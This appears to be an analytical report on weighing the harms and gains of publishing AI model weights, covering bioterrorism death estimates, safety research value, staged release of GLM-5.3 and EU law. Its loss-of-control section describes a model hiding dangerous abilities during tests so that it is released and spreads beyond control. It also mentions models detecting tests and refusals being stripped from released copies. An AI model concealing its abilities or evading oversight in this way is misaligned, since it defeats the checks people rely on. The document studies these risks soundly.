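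The share of firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. The share fell because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws a year to 2,800 and attackers exploit 14 each year, the share falls by that amount without any drop in attacks. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but they do not show that losses fell. The study also covers only the fixes that firms produced, not whether users installed them.

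The programme shows that defenders can benefit from an advanced model without its weights becoming public, but also that some defenders may be left out. Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws had no access either. Researchers who had previously searched only the participating firms' software filed 57% fewer reports of flaws in that software, and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. An open release would have given the model to the excluded firms and researchers, but also to attackers.

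### Calculating the gain

An assessor can estimate the gain from each kind of work with one formula:

*Gain per year = risk addressed × share of it that the extra work removes × share of that work impossible without open weights*

The risk addressed is the expected yearly harm that the work could reduce. For audits, this is mainly harm from the model. For research, it can include harm from other AI systems, and for defence, it can include harm from attacks that do not involve the model. Each share of the work should be weighted by value, because one study may prevent more harm than a hundred others.

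The last factor depends on what the developer would offer if it kept the weights closed. Structured access lets chosen outsiders study a model in depth without taking a copy. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe several ways to provide it. A research interface can run an auditor's experiments on the developer's machines. Auditors might develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. There is a precedent for on-site work in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

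An invented example shows how much structured access matters. Suppose that 40% of the value of safety research on an open model comes from work that needs only the model's answers, and 30% from work on internals that researchers could have done with another open model. Another 24% comes from work that needs this model's internals but could be done through a research interface, and the last 6% from work that needs a private copy. Without the open weights, 30% of the value would be lost if the developer offered only an ordinary service, but only 6% would be lost if it offered structured access through a research interface.

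The table applies the formula to all three kinds of work.

| | Audits | Research | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed per year | $50 million | $500 million | $400 million | – |
| Share the extra work removes | 10% | 1% | 2% | – |
| Value of all the extra work | $5 million | $5 million | $8 million | $18 million |
| Share impossible without open weights, if the alternative is an ordinary service | 40% | 30% | 50% | – |
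| Gain from release | $2 million | $1.5 million | $4 million | $7.5 million |
| Share impossible without open weights, if the alternative is structured access | 5% | 6% | 20% | – |
| Gain from release | $0.25 million | $0.3 million | $1.6 million | $2.15 million |

Crediting the release with all the work done on the model would put the gain at $18 million a year, more than eight times the correct figure if structured access is the alternative. Download counts and lists of papers make this mistake more likely because they measure how much people use a model, not what they would have done without it. In this example, the availability of structured access reduces the gain from defence less than it reduces the other two, because some defenders need to keep their data on their own machines.

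The assessor should measure the gain from release against the access that the developer would actually provide without it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires it. They also note that nobody has settled how to design a research interface that is both flexible and secure, since some internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. If there is a 25% chance that the developer would offer structured access, the expected gain from release is about $6.2 million. A binding commitment to provide that access would reduce the gain to $2.15 million. Greenblatt similarly expects the benefits of open weights to be substantially lower if AI companies give safety researchers better access.

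The share of risk that the extra work removes is usually the least certain input. Even Mosk measured flaws and exploitation rather than losses, and no comparable measurement exists for safety research. If research could remove between 0.1% and 3% of the risk it addresses, its gain in the example ranges from $150,000 to $4.5 million a year when the alternative is an ordinary service. This uncertainty matters most for loss of control, where even a tiny reduction in risk could be worth a great deal. Greenblatt thinks the benefit there could outweigh many deaths from misuse.

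Some work on open models increases risk, so the assessor should subtract the added risk from the estimated gains. Greenblatt notes that outsiders can use the weights to advance AI's general abilities, which he thinks is probably harmful on balance. Criminals can also use published attacks before anyone has fixed the faults that make them possible.

The gain from defence is easy to count twice. If the misuse estimate already assumes that attacks are less likely to succeed because defenders use the model, adding the gain from defence would count the same prevented attacks again. As with harm, the gain counts only until another open model would have made the same work possible.

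## Combining risks that move in opposite directions

In the invented examples above, publishing a model's weights instead of keeping the model closed adds $20 million a year in expected harm and brings $7.5 million a year in gains, for a net cost of $12.5 million a year. An assessor can subtract the gains from the harm because both are in dollars and describe losses that someone could eventually measure. Combining the effects is much harder when a release makes bioterrorism more likely but may make AI systems less likely to escape human control.

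### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a rare attempt to put numbers on both sides. His June 2025 essay, *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compares this with a world in which nobody releases them and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a severe pandemic. His inputs are:

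- COVID-19 killed about 30 million people.
- Open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.
- Each death costs $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, which makes the total $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.
- The chance of an AI takeover is roughly 30%, and AI will kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, through takeover and in other ways.

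Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness could outweigh these deaths. Openness would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% above what the same model would achieve as a closed service. His case for release therefore depends on lowering the risk of AI takeover. He thinks the reduction from outside safety research and greater public awareness probably outweighs the deaths, but he does not estimate its size.

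He thinks open release would probably become harmful once models could make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help. He is less sure about models that speed up research into new biological weapons. He opposes releases that reveal important technical advances to competitors. If governments and companies looked likely to handle later risks well, he would no longer accept the deaths, because the extra research would prevent less harm.

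Two months later, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he estimated that gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 deaths. He thought it only 25% likely that the model met OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology. The baseline also differed because other open models already existed. He said the estimate would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if the other models were always at least as safe. He judged the release good on balance but was reluctant to endorse it because of the deaths he expected. He also expected Redwood to use the model in its own research.

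Some readers thought even 2,000 was too high. One replied that gpt-oss had been trained to do well on tests and made up facts too often to be dangerous, and Greenblatt accepted that it might be less capable than it appeared. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that written tests don't measure manual skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample.

### Checking the deaths

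The inputs for the first estimate don't produce its total of 100,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

Greenblatt says the harm is heavy-tailed, which means rare, extreme events account for much of the average. One combination that fits his description is a 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths plus a 0.02% annual chance of 350 million. The larger pandemic would contribute 70,000 of the 100,000 expected deaths per year, although it would happen only once in 5,000 years on average.

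Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. He assumed that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI or other tools also help to discover dangerous viruses, deaths rise to 50,000 a year.

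Righetti's 14,000 is a median, while Greenblatt's 100,000 is a mean, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, and 1.0% of that is 25,000. His median is lower than 25,000 because his simulations include a few very deadly outcomes. If his estimates roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, their mean is about four times the median. AI would then add roughly 50,000 deaths a year, about half of Greenblatt's figure.

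The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 had already done. That increase of 1.2 percentage points adds 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average such epidemic kills about 8.3 million people.

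Greenblatt's total is therefore credible as an order of magnitude. But both studies estimate what AI adds, whereas he estimates what open weights add. These estimates are comparable only if closed models' safeguards work well. The survey gives this assumption some support. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. They put it at 0.4% if leading models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from keeping the weights closed. Greenblatt thinks DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut it by half or two-thirds.

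Astral Codex Ten is less worried about bioterrorism, because the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. It expects AI to make small attacks slightly worse before making enormous ones possible, and it expects governments to ban open models after the first deaths. But the median is a poor measure of the risk here, since nearly all the expected deaths come from rare events. A ban also wouldn't remove existing copies, so it would help only if the models released by then couldn't enable enormous attacks.

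### Why an unmeasurable number decides the result

There are about 8 billion people in the world, so lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.00125 percentage points prevents 100,000 deaths in expectation. On Greenblatt's figures, AI kills 20% of humanity in expectation. A year of harm from the open models would be worth accepting if they reduced that 20% to 19.99875%, preventing one in every 16,000 expected deaths.

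Nobody can measure a change that small. Researchers cannot run the world twice, and the starting figure of 20% is itself a personal judgement that could easily be wrong by many percentage points. Yet the assumed change determines the answer:

| Assumed effect of open weights on the chance of everyone dying | Net result of one year's harm |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.01 percentage points | 700,000 lives saved |
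| No effect, or left out | 100,000 lives lost |
| Rises by 0.01 percentage points | 900,000 lives lost |

A better estimate of bioterrorism deaths would hardly help, since halving the estimate to 50,000 changes none of the signs in the table. People who also count future generations will give the unmeasured effect even more weight, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

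### Does openness make loss of control more or less likely?

The framework by Tse and colleagues takes the middle row because it leaves out loss of control. They promise to add it if evidence appears that open release makes it worse. That is a defensible way to list known risks, but in a sum the omission changes the total. It removes the benefit Greenblatt relies on, so the models he describes would fail on his own figures.

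A lack of evidence for a failure is also less reassuring when that failure would be hard to observe. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay described how a powerful model might hide its abilities during the developer's tests, leading the developer to publish it and copies to spread beyond anyone's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tests that still work when a model can detect testing and may understate its abilities.

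Even a small chance of this would matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model hides dangerous abilities and intentions, a 10% chance that the tests then miss them, and a 1% chance that the released copies go on to kill everyone when a closed model would not have. Together, these give a 1 in 100,000 chance, or 80,000 expected deaths. Added to the 100,000 deaths already expected from the release, this nearly doubles the total. These inputs are guesses, as are the ones that favour release.

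The 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that the danger from open models is at least as severe as the danger inside AI companies. It reports that most researchers its author spoke to disagreed. They expected trouble to appear first in the more capable closed models, which would give the world time to stop further open releases. The essay raises four objections:

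- Companies might not report what they find.
- Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as serious evidence.
- Other developers might keep releasing models anyway.
- Governments have not committed to stopping them.

It also argues that one powerful open model creates roughly the same risk as many of the same class. If so, nearly all the added risk comes from the first open release at a new level of ability. A control researcher replied that well-controlled AI systems could defend against uncontrolled ones, so it would still help if the most powerful developers controlled theirs. This reply is stronger when closed models are well ahead of open ones.

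A 2026 follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, adds that Anthropic relies on trained-in guardrails as a defence against loss of control, and that these offer little protection in an open model. Anthropic said in July 2026 that open models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse and of failing to behave as intended, but it wants testing to settle whether they do. Testing is a sensible way to find dangerous skills, but it can't settle that question for a model that recognises the test.

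Whether open weights raise or lower risk probably depends on how capable the model is. A model that cannot act alone for long is useful to safety researchers and unlikely to escape anyone's control. A model that can run its own research and copy itself is more dangerous if its weights are open, and Greenblatt expects openness to switch from reducing risk to increasing it at about that point. An assessor should therefore estimate the effect separately for each level of capability and include at least one case in which openness increases the risk. Because open models trail closed ones by only months, the assessor also needs to check whether the model under review already meets Greenblatt's conditions.

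### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open weights care most about who will control AI. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power unsustainably. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter supporting open weights, warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in a few hands. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases will strengthen government agencies as well as companies. Axios observes that how a company makes money can help predict which side it takes.

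The effect of openness on power is less certain than its supporters suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open weights probably increase competition among companies that build applications, but their effect on competition among model developers is unclear. Anthropic worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. It considers whether those models are open irrelevant, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, count wider control over AI as a benefit of openness, but suggest that democratic oversight of developers could provide some of that benefit with less risk.

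Concentration of power has no agreed unit. An assessor can count the companies able to supply a given capability, or record their market shares and prices. If a release increases the number of suppliers from 4 to 12, the assessor can value lower prices in dollars, but there is no accepted way to convert the political value of eight more suppliers into dollars or lives. The assessor could instead estimate the chance that someone uses AI to seize a government, which Greenblatt thinks public awareness would reduce. That estimate would be as hard to test as the chance of an AI takeover.

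### Whether the sum is legitimate

Even with perfect numbers, a net figure would not show who gains and who loses. If the 100,000 deaths a year were spread evenly across the world's population, each person would face an added risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year. Everyone could rationally accept that in exchange for a larger fall in the risk of dying in an AI takeover. But a pandemic kills more people where health care is poor, and people there have no say in a developer's decision. Greenblatt recognises this problem and calls such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, has approved it.

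The two sides also differ in the quality of their evidence. Righetti's range for bioterrorism deaths spans a factor of about 250, but he builds it from inputs that others can challenge one at a time, such as the number of trained biologists. There is no such model of how openness affects takeover risk. Waiting for data won't fix this quickly. Casper and colleagues note that the decentralised spread of open models makes their use hard to track and cost-benefit analysis harder. And if a release adds a 0.12% yearly chance of a pandemic, there is about a 99% chance that it will cause none in ten years, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the estimate was too high.

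None of this makes weighing harms against gains wrong in principle. Governments approve vaccines that harm a few people because the vaccines save many more. But regulators can count the people harmed and the people saved in a vaccine trial, and most patients can refuse the vaccine.

### Netting, separate figures and ceilings

An assessor can present the result as a single net figure. This is simple and requires the assessor to state every trade-off, but the least certain input can determine the answer. The assessor can instead give a separate figure for each type of risk, which keeps the uncertainty visible and doesn't require a common unit. Decision-makers must then weigh the risks themselves, which is honest but also lets them ignore an inconvenient figure.

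The third way is to set a fixed ceiling on the risk of catastrophic misuse. No gain can justify a release above the ceiling, but gains and harms can be weighed as usual below it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) seems to take this approach. It recommends rigorous cost-benefit analysis of open releases, but calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep open weights for its two lower tiers of AI and bar them for the top tier, because developers lose control when they release the weights.

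An invented example with three models and a ceiling of 10,000 expected misuse deaths a year shows how the methods differ:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from misuse per year | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths prevented per year, best guess | 3,000 | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Net figure alone | Release | Release | Withhold |
| Ceiling alone | Release | Withhold | Release |
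| Ceiling, then net figure | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

A ceiling by itself allows Model C, which does more harm than good, so it cannot replace weighing harms against benefits. A ceiling also blocks Model B, and if the best guess is right, withholding that model leads to 300,000 more deaths a year. A strict believer in expected value would reject the ceiling for that reason.

The best argument for the ceiling is that the best guess for Model B is easy to get wrong and tempting to inflate. A developer that wants to publish can always claim a slightly larger fall in takeover risk, and nobody can disprove the claim. Release is also permanent, so a mistake in favour of publishing lasts longer than a mistake against it. But a ceiling should not last forever. Seger and colleagues expect some models to be too risky to release at first, and think they may become safe to release later as society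 gets better at coping with the risks.

The definition of a ceiling matters as much as its level. A limit on what a model can do is easier to check before release than a limit on expected harm, but only the limit on expected harm accounts for defences such as DNA screening. The ceiling should cover total harm, not just what each release adds. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that marginal risk analysis first needs a stable threshold of tolerable risk. For heavy-tailed harms, the rule must specify how cautious an estimate to use. If the ceiling were a 2% yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate of 1.0% would pass, but the top of his range, about 13%, would fail.

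### Break-even analysis

When an assessor can't estimate a gain, it may still be possible to calculate how large the gain would have to be:

*Required fall in the chance of catastrophe = (deaths the release causes − deaths its measured gains prevent) / deaths in the catastrophe*

The table applies this to a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, with no measured gains.

| Estimate | Added deaths | Required fall in the chance of everyone dying |
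|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, amateur-level bioweapons help | 100,000 a year | 0.00125 percentage points |
| Righetti, median increase | 12,000 a year | 0.00015 percentage points |
| Greenblatt, gpt-oss | 2,000 | 0.000025 percentage points |

These break-even requirements give little guidance because almost any release would seem to meet them. Even a release that killed 8 million people a year would need to lower extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Equally, a rise of 0.00125 percentage points would double the expected deaths from the release in Greenblatt's example. Break-even figures for extinction are therefore useful mainly for showing that the decision depends on a judgement about whether the release raises or lowers that risk.

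An assessor can learn somewhat more by breaking the gain into parts. On Greenblatt's figures, open weights must prevent about 0.006% of the expected deaths from AI, or one in 16,000, to break even. Suppose that all the safety research on an open model prevents 0.1% of those deaths, the low end of the range in the earlier research example. If 30% of that research would be impossible without the weights, the release prevents 0.03%, about five times the requirement. If the developer would otherwise offer structured access, only 6% of the research would be impossible without the release, which would then roughly break even. The research estimate is still a guess, but the comparison shows that a commitment to give researchers access could change the answer.

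Break-even analysis works best when someone could observe the required gain. In the dollar example at the start of this section, audits and research bring gains of $3.5 million a year, so defence would have to add $16.5 million to offset the $20 million of harm. If half of the defensive work is impossible without open weights, defensive work as a whole would have to prevent about 8% of the $400 million in losses it addresses, instead of the 2% assumed earlier. If the developer offered structured access as the alternative, the requirement would be about 24%. Insurers and security companies can say whether a tool has ever cut losses that much. If none has come close, the assessor can conclude that defence won't offset the remaining harm, without estimating the exact value of defence.

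## Deciding on release and checking the estimate afterwards

After estimating the harms and gains, a developer can keep the model private, offer it as a service, let vetted researchers study it, give the weights only to approved users, or publish them for everyone. Staged release means moving through these options in order, and only the last is irreversible.

Tse and colleagues set out rules for this choice in their November 2026 framework. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the other three work for Z.AI, which publishes open models.

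### Why an open model reaches the limit sooner

The framework sets the limit by weighing four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and who oversees them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, from criminals to faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, especially the abilities that an attack cannot succeed without.
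- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance through software repairs or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model crosses it at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because more people can use and modify the open model and nobody oversees them all.

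The earlier example, with 1,000 attackers a year and a loss of $2 million per success, illustrates this argument numerically. If a developer accepts at most $12 million a year in added harm and no similar model is available yet, a closed service that helps 10% of attackers reaches the limit when it raises their chance of success by six percentage points. An open version that 60% of attackers can use reaches the limit at one percentage point.

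The sixfold difference depends on how well the closed service's safeguards work. If the safeguards let 30% of attackers get help, the closed model's limit falls to two points, only twice the open model's. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models should have a higher threshold only if their developers govern them effectively.

An assessor should also avoid penalising an open model twice for the same weakness. The framework's lower threshold applies to the score of the model as released. If the assessor tests a fine-tuned copy instead, the score already includes the effect of tampering, so only the wider access still justifies a lower threshold.

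Better defences raise the limit. If faster repairs halved the loss per success, the open model could add two percentage points instead of one and stay within the limit. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might also rise over time as outsiders find and report threats. But a developer cannot choose which countries receive the weights, so it should not base the estimate on the best-prepared country's defences.

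### Three zones and no numbers

Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. The last column shows one way to turn the zones into a numerical rule, using the $12 million limit, but it is not part of their framework.

| Zone | Test in the framework | Decision | Possible numerical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights | Even the top of the range is below $12 million |
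| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take extra measures | Restrict or stage the release | Expected harm is below $12 million, but the top of the range is above it |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release | Expected harm is above $12 million |

The framework takes its red lines from a companion document by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, although the open-weight framework leaves loss of control out of its own list of risks. The framework itself has no numerical thresholds and calls for "holistic judgment", so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer assessing its own model could choose the convenient one. Outsiders had the same problem with gpt-oss because OpenAI did not publish its thresholds.

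Tse and colleagues say that risk estimates for open models are more uncertain than those for closed ones, and that the decision should reflect this. Under the numerical rule, for example, a model with expected harm of $9 million is green if the range is $7 million to $11 million, but yellow if the range is $2 million to $30 million.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights, because the usual measures for a yellow model, such as identity checks and filters, no longer apply once someone downloads the weights. A staged release that ends in full publication therefore only postpones the harm unless something changes along the way. Tests might show that the model is less dangerous than feared, or defenders might use the time to repair their systems.

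Other proposals differ mainly in what should happen when evidence is missing. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. In *Transformer*, the same researchers write that more advanced models would face stricter conditions, and that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes, as with restricted medical databases.

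The comparison is imperfect because a hospital can log every search of its database, but a developer cannot see what an approved user does with a copy of the weights. One leak would turn a restricted release into an open one, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. An assessor should therefore treat restricted weights as open after a delay, and estimate the annual chance of a leak. If that chance is 10%, the weights have about a 41% chance of leaking within five years.

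A strict burden of proof would keep most current models closed, because few developers produce suitable evidence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose "proportional evaluation", which means evaluations designed for the risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met their standards, PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

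This result is consistent with the earlier finding that only one of ten major developers had reported testing a modified version of its model. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent. Both measure what developers evaluated and reported, so a model can fail every standard and still be harmless. Missing tests should widen the estimate's range, which under the numerical rule would move many models from green to yellow.

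### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of highly capable models have safety duties whether or not they publish the weights. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, exempt free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

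The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

Tse and colleagues report that someone who modifies a model also takes on a developer's duties if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that removes a model's refusals and sells the result in Europe might meet that test, but regulators would struggle to enforce the duties against someone who uploads such a version anonymously. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

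EU law also limits how much testing regulators can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that an evaluation must be informative enough for its purpose, and that regulators should choose a less burdensome one if it works equally well. Testing a model by maliciously fine-tuning it is expensive, but easy to defend under this principle when the weights are open, because a cheaper test of the model as released doesn't measure what it could do after such fine-tuning.

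Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and these powers took effect in August 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters who expected early government restrictions saw the powers as the earliest plausible trigger. A recall could not remove private copies of open weights, so the powers are much more useful before a release than after it.

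The United States imposes no comparable duties. Its voluntary safety checks leave out open models, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into any model, according to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Developers can set conditions in a licence, but these may apply to very few users. Ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that offer the model to others as a service. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions.

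### GLM-5.3: what two weeks could show

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was unexpectedly good at hacking. The company had trained it to find software flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks, which Z.AI had not intended. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI's documentation acknowledged these abilities had grown faster than expected. On ExploitGym, a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 105 and its predecessor 29 when each had two hours.

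Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights on 28 August. Three days later, a start-up called Abliteration launched a product based on GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, Sun Media reports. The company markets the product for offensive hacking and security testing, and says it still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

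Two weeks is enough for partners to check the developer's test scores, look for crude faults in the refusal training, and use the model to find flaws in their own software. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Each flaw that defenders repaired before 28 August left attackers with one fewer to exploit using the published weights.

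The delay could show much less about what would happen after publication. Like the three-month trial in the earlier example, it was too short to reveal rare attacks, and could not show what other people would later build from the weights. NTIA quotes the view that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

Much of the protection Z.AI described was also outside the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and refusal training. Only the refusal training comes with the download, and it is easy to remove. Moonshot at least changed the model that people downloaded, by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

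Before the tests were finished, Z.AI had also announced how long the delay would last. It could still have postponed the release again, and that option had some value. But an outsider cannot tell which test result would have stopped the release. Developers could fix this by stating publicly, before testing begins, which results would lead them to keep the weights closed.

A passed test should lower the risk estimate more if the test catches a larger share of unsafe models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe to publish, and the tests never fail a safe model. If they catch 5% of unsafe models, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%. If they catch half, it falls to 5.3%, and if they catch 90%, to about 1.1%. An assessor who has no estimate of the catch rate should lower the risk estimate only slightly after a pass.

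A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, the delay was the first that a Chinese developer had publicly justified on safety grounds, and called it a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. The delay looks like progress compared with publishing at once. But Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI, and the framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, so an assessor should look for more independent judgements.

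On 17 August, while the weights were still closed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Neither fact makes the warning wrong, but it was a forecast and did not estimate the size of the effect.

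*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 had done badly on ExploitBench. That result is poor evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same test. The lack of reported attacks in the weeks after 28 August is somewhat better evidence, but how much better depends on how many attacks outsiders would have noticed.

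### What becomes visible after a release

Thousands of models modified to remove refusals were already available on Hugging Face when Transformer published its article, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, but the delay did not prevent these copies. Casper and colleagues add that hosting sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for the effects of tampering would take a lot of computing power.

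These counts can be used to estimate only the chance that a stripped copy will become available, which is close to 100% for a popular model. They don't measure how many people attempt attacks, because many users of uncensored models are researchers, security testers or people who find refusals annoying, and many copies may have hardly any users. An assessor who treated each modified model as an incident would greatly overstate misuse.

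The best-documented misuse of open models is the making of child sexual abuse imagery. Thiel and colleagues (2023) could identify the models used partly because offenders shared the images on forums that investigators could study. Even for this misuse, the count leaves out images that people make and keep on a private computer.

Hacking leaves less evidence of which model was used. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so an assessor should find out which model the attackers used before counting the attack against open weights. *Beyond the Binary* also mentions allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models despite a ban in the licence.

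The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. Criminal use is probably even harder to track, because criminals have far more reason than businesses to hide what they run.

Few recorded incidents could also mean that there is little misuse. Terrorists have preferred cheap, reliable weapons to sophisticated ones, and a criminal with working methods may see no reason to change them. A period without recorded catastrophic misuse is some evidence of safety, so *Beyond the Binary* slightly overstates the point when it says that the absence of such misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an incident was to be discovered.

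### Updating the estimate

An attack enters the public record as misuse of a particular open model only if it is noticed, traced to that model and disclosed. Suppose that victims notice half of all attacks, investigators find signs of AI in 10% of those, they identify the model in 20% of those cases, and half of the findings become public. Then 0.5% of attacks, or one in 200, would be recorded.

Now suppose that an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to cause 20 or 200 successful attacks a year, which makes the expected number 110. If attacks are independent, the chance of a year without any on record is:

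*Chance of no recorded attacks = e^(−attacks per year × chance that each is recorded)*

The chance of recording no attacks in a year is about 90% if the true rate is 20 attacks a year, and about 37% if it is 200. Recording none therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 29%, and the expected number of attacks from 110 to 72. Recording one would raise the probability to 80% and the expected number to about 164.

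| Chance that an attack is recorded | Probability of 200 attacks a year, after none on record | After one on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.5% | 29% | 80% |
| 0.05% | 48% | 90% |

In the top row, 200 attacks would have produced about 20 records, so seeing only zero or one practically rules out the higher rate. In the bottom row, a year with so few records barely changes the estimate. Closed models are probably closer to the top row than open models are, because their developers keep logs and can report abuse. Counts of known incidents therefore make open models look safer, relative to closed ones, than they are.

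The calculation covers only the kinds of attack the assessor has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate their probabilities. This can add risks to the list, but inventing a scenario doesn't show that the risk is large.

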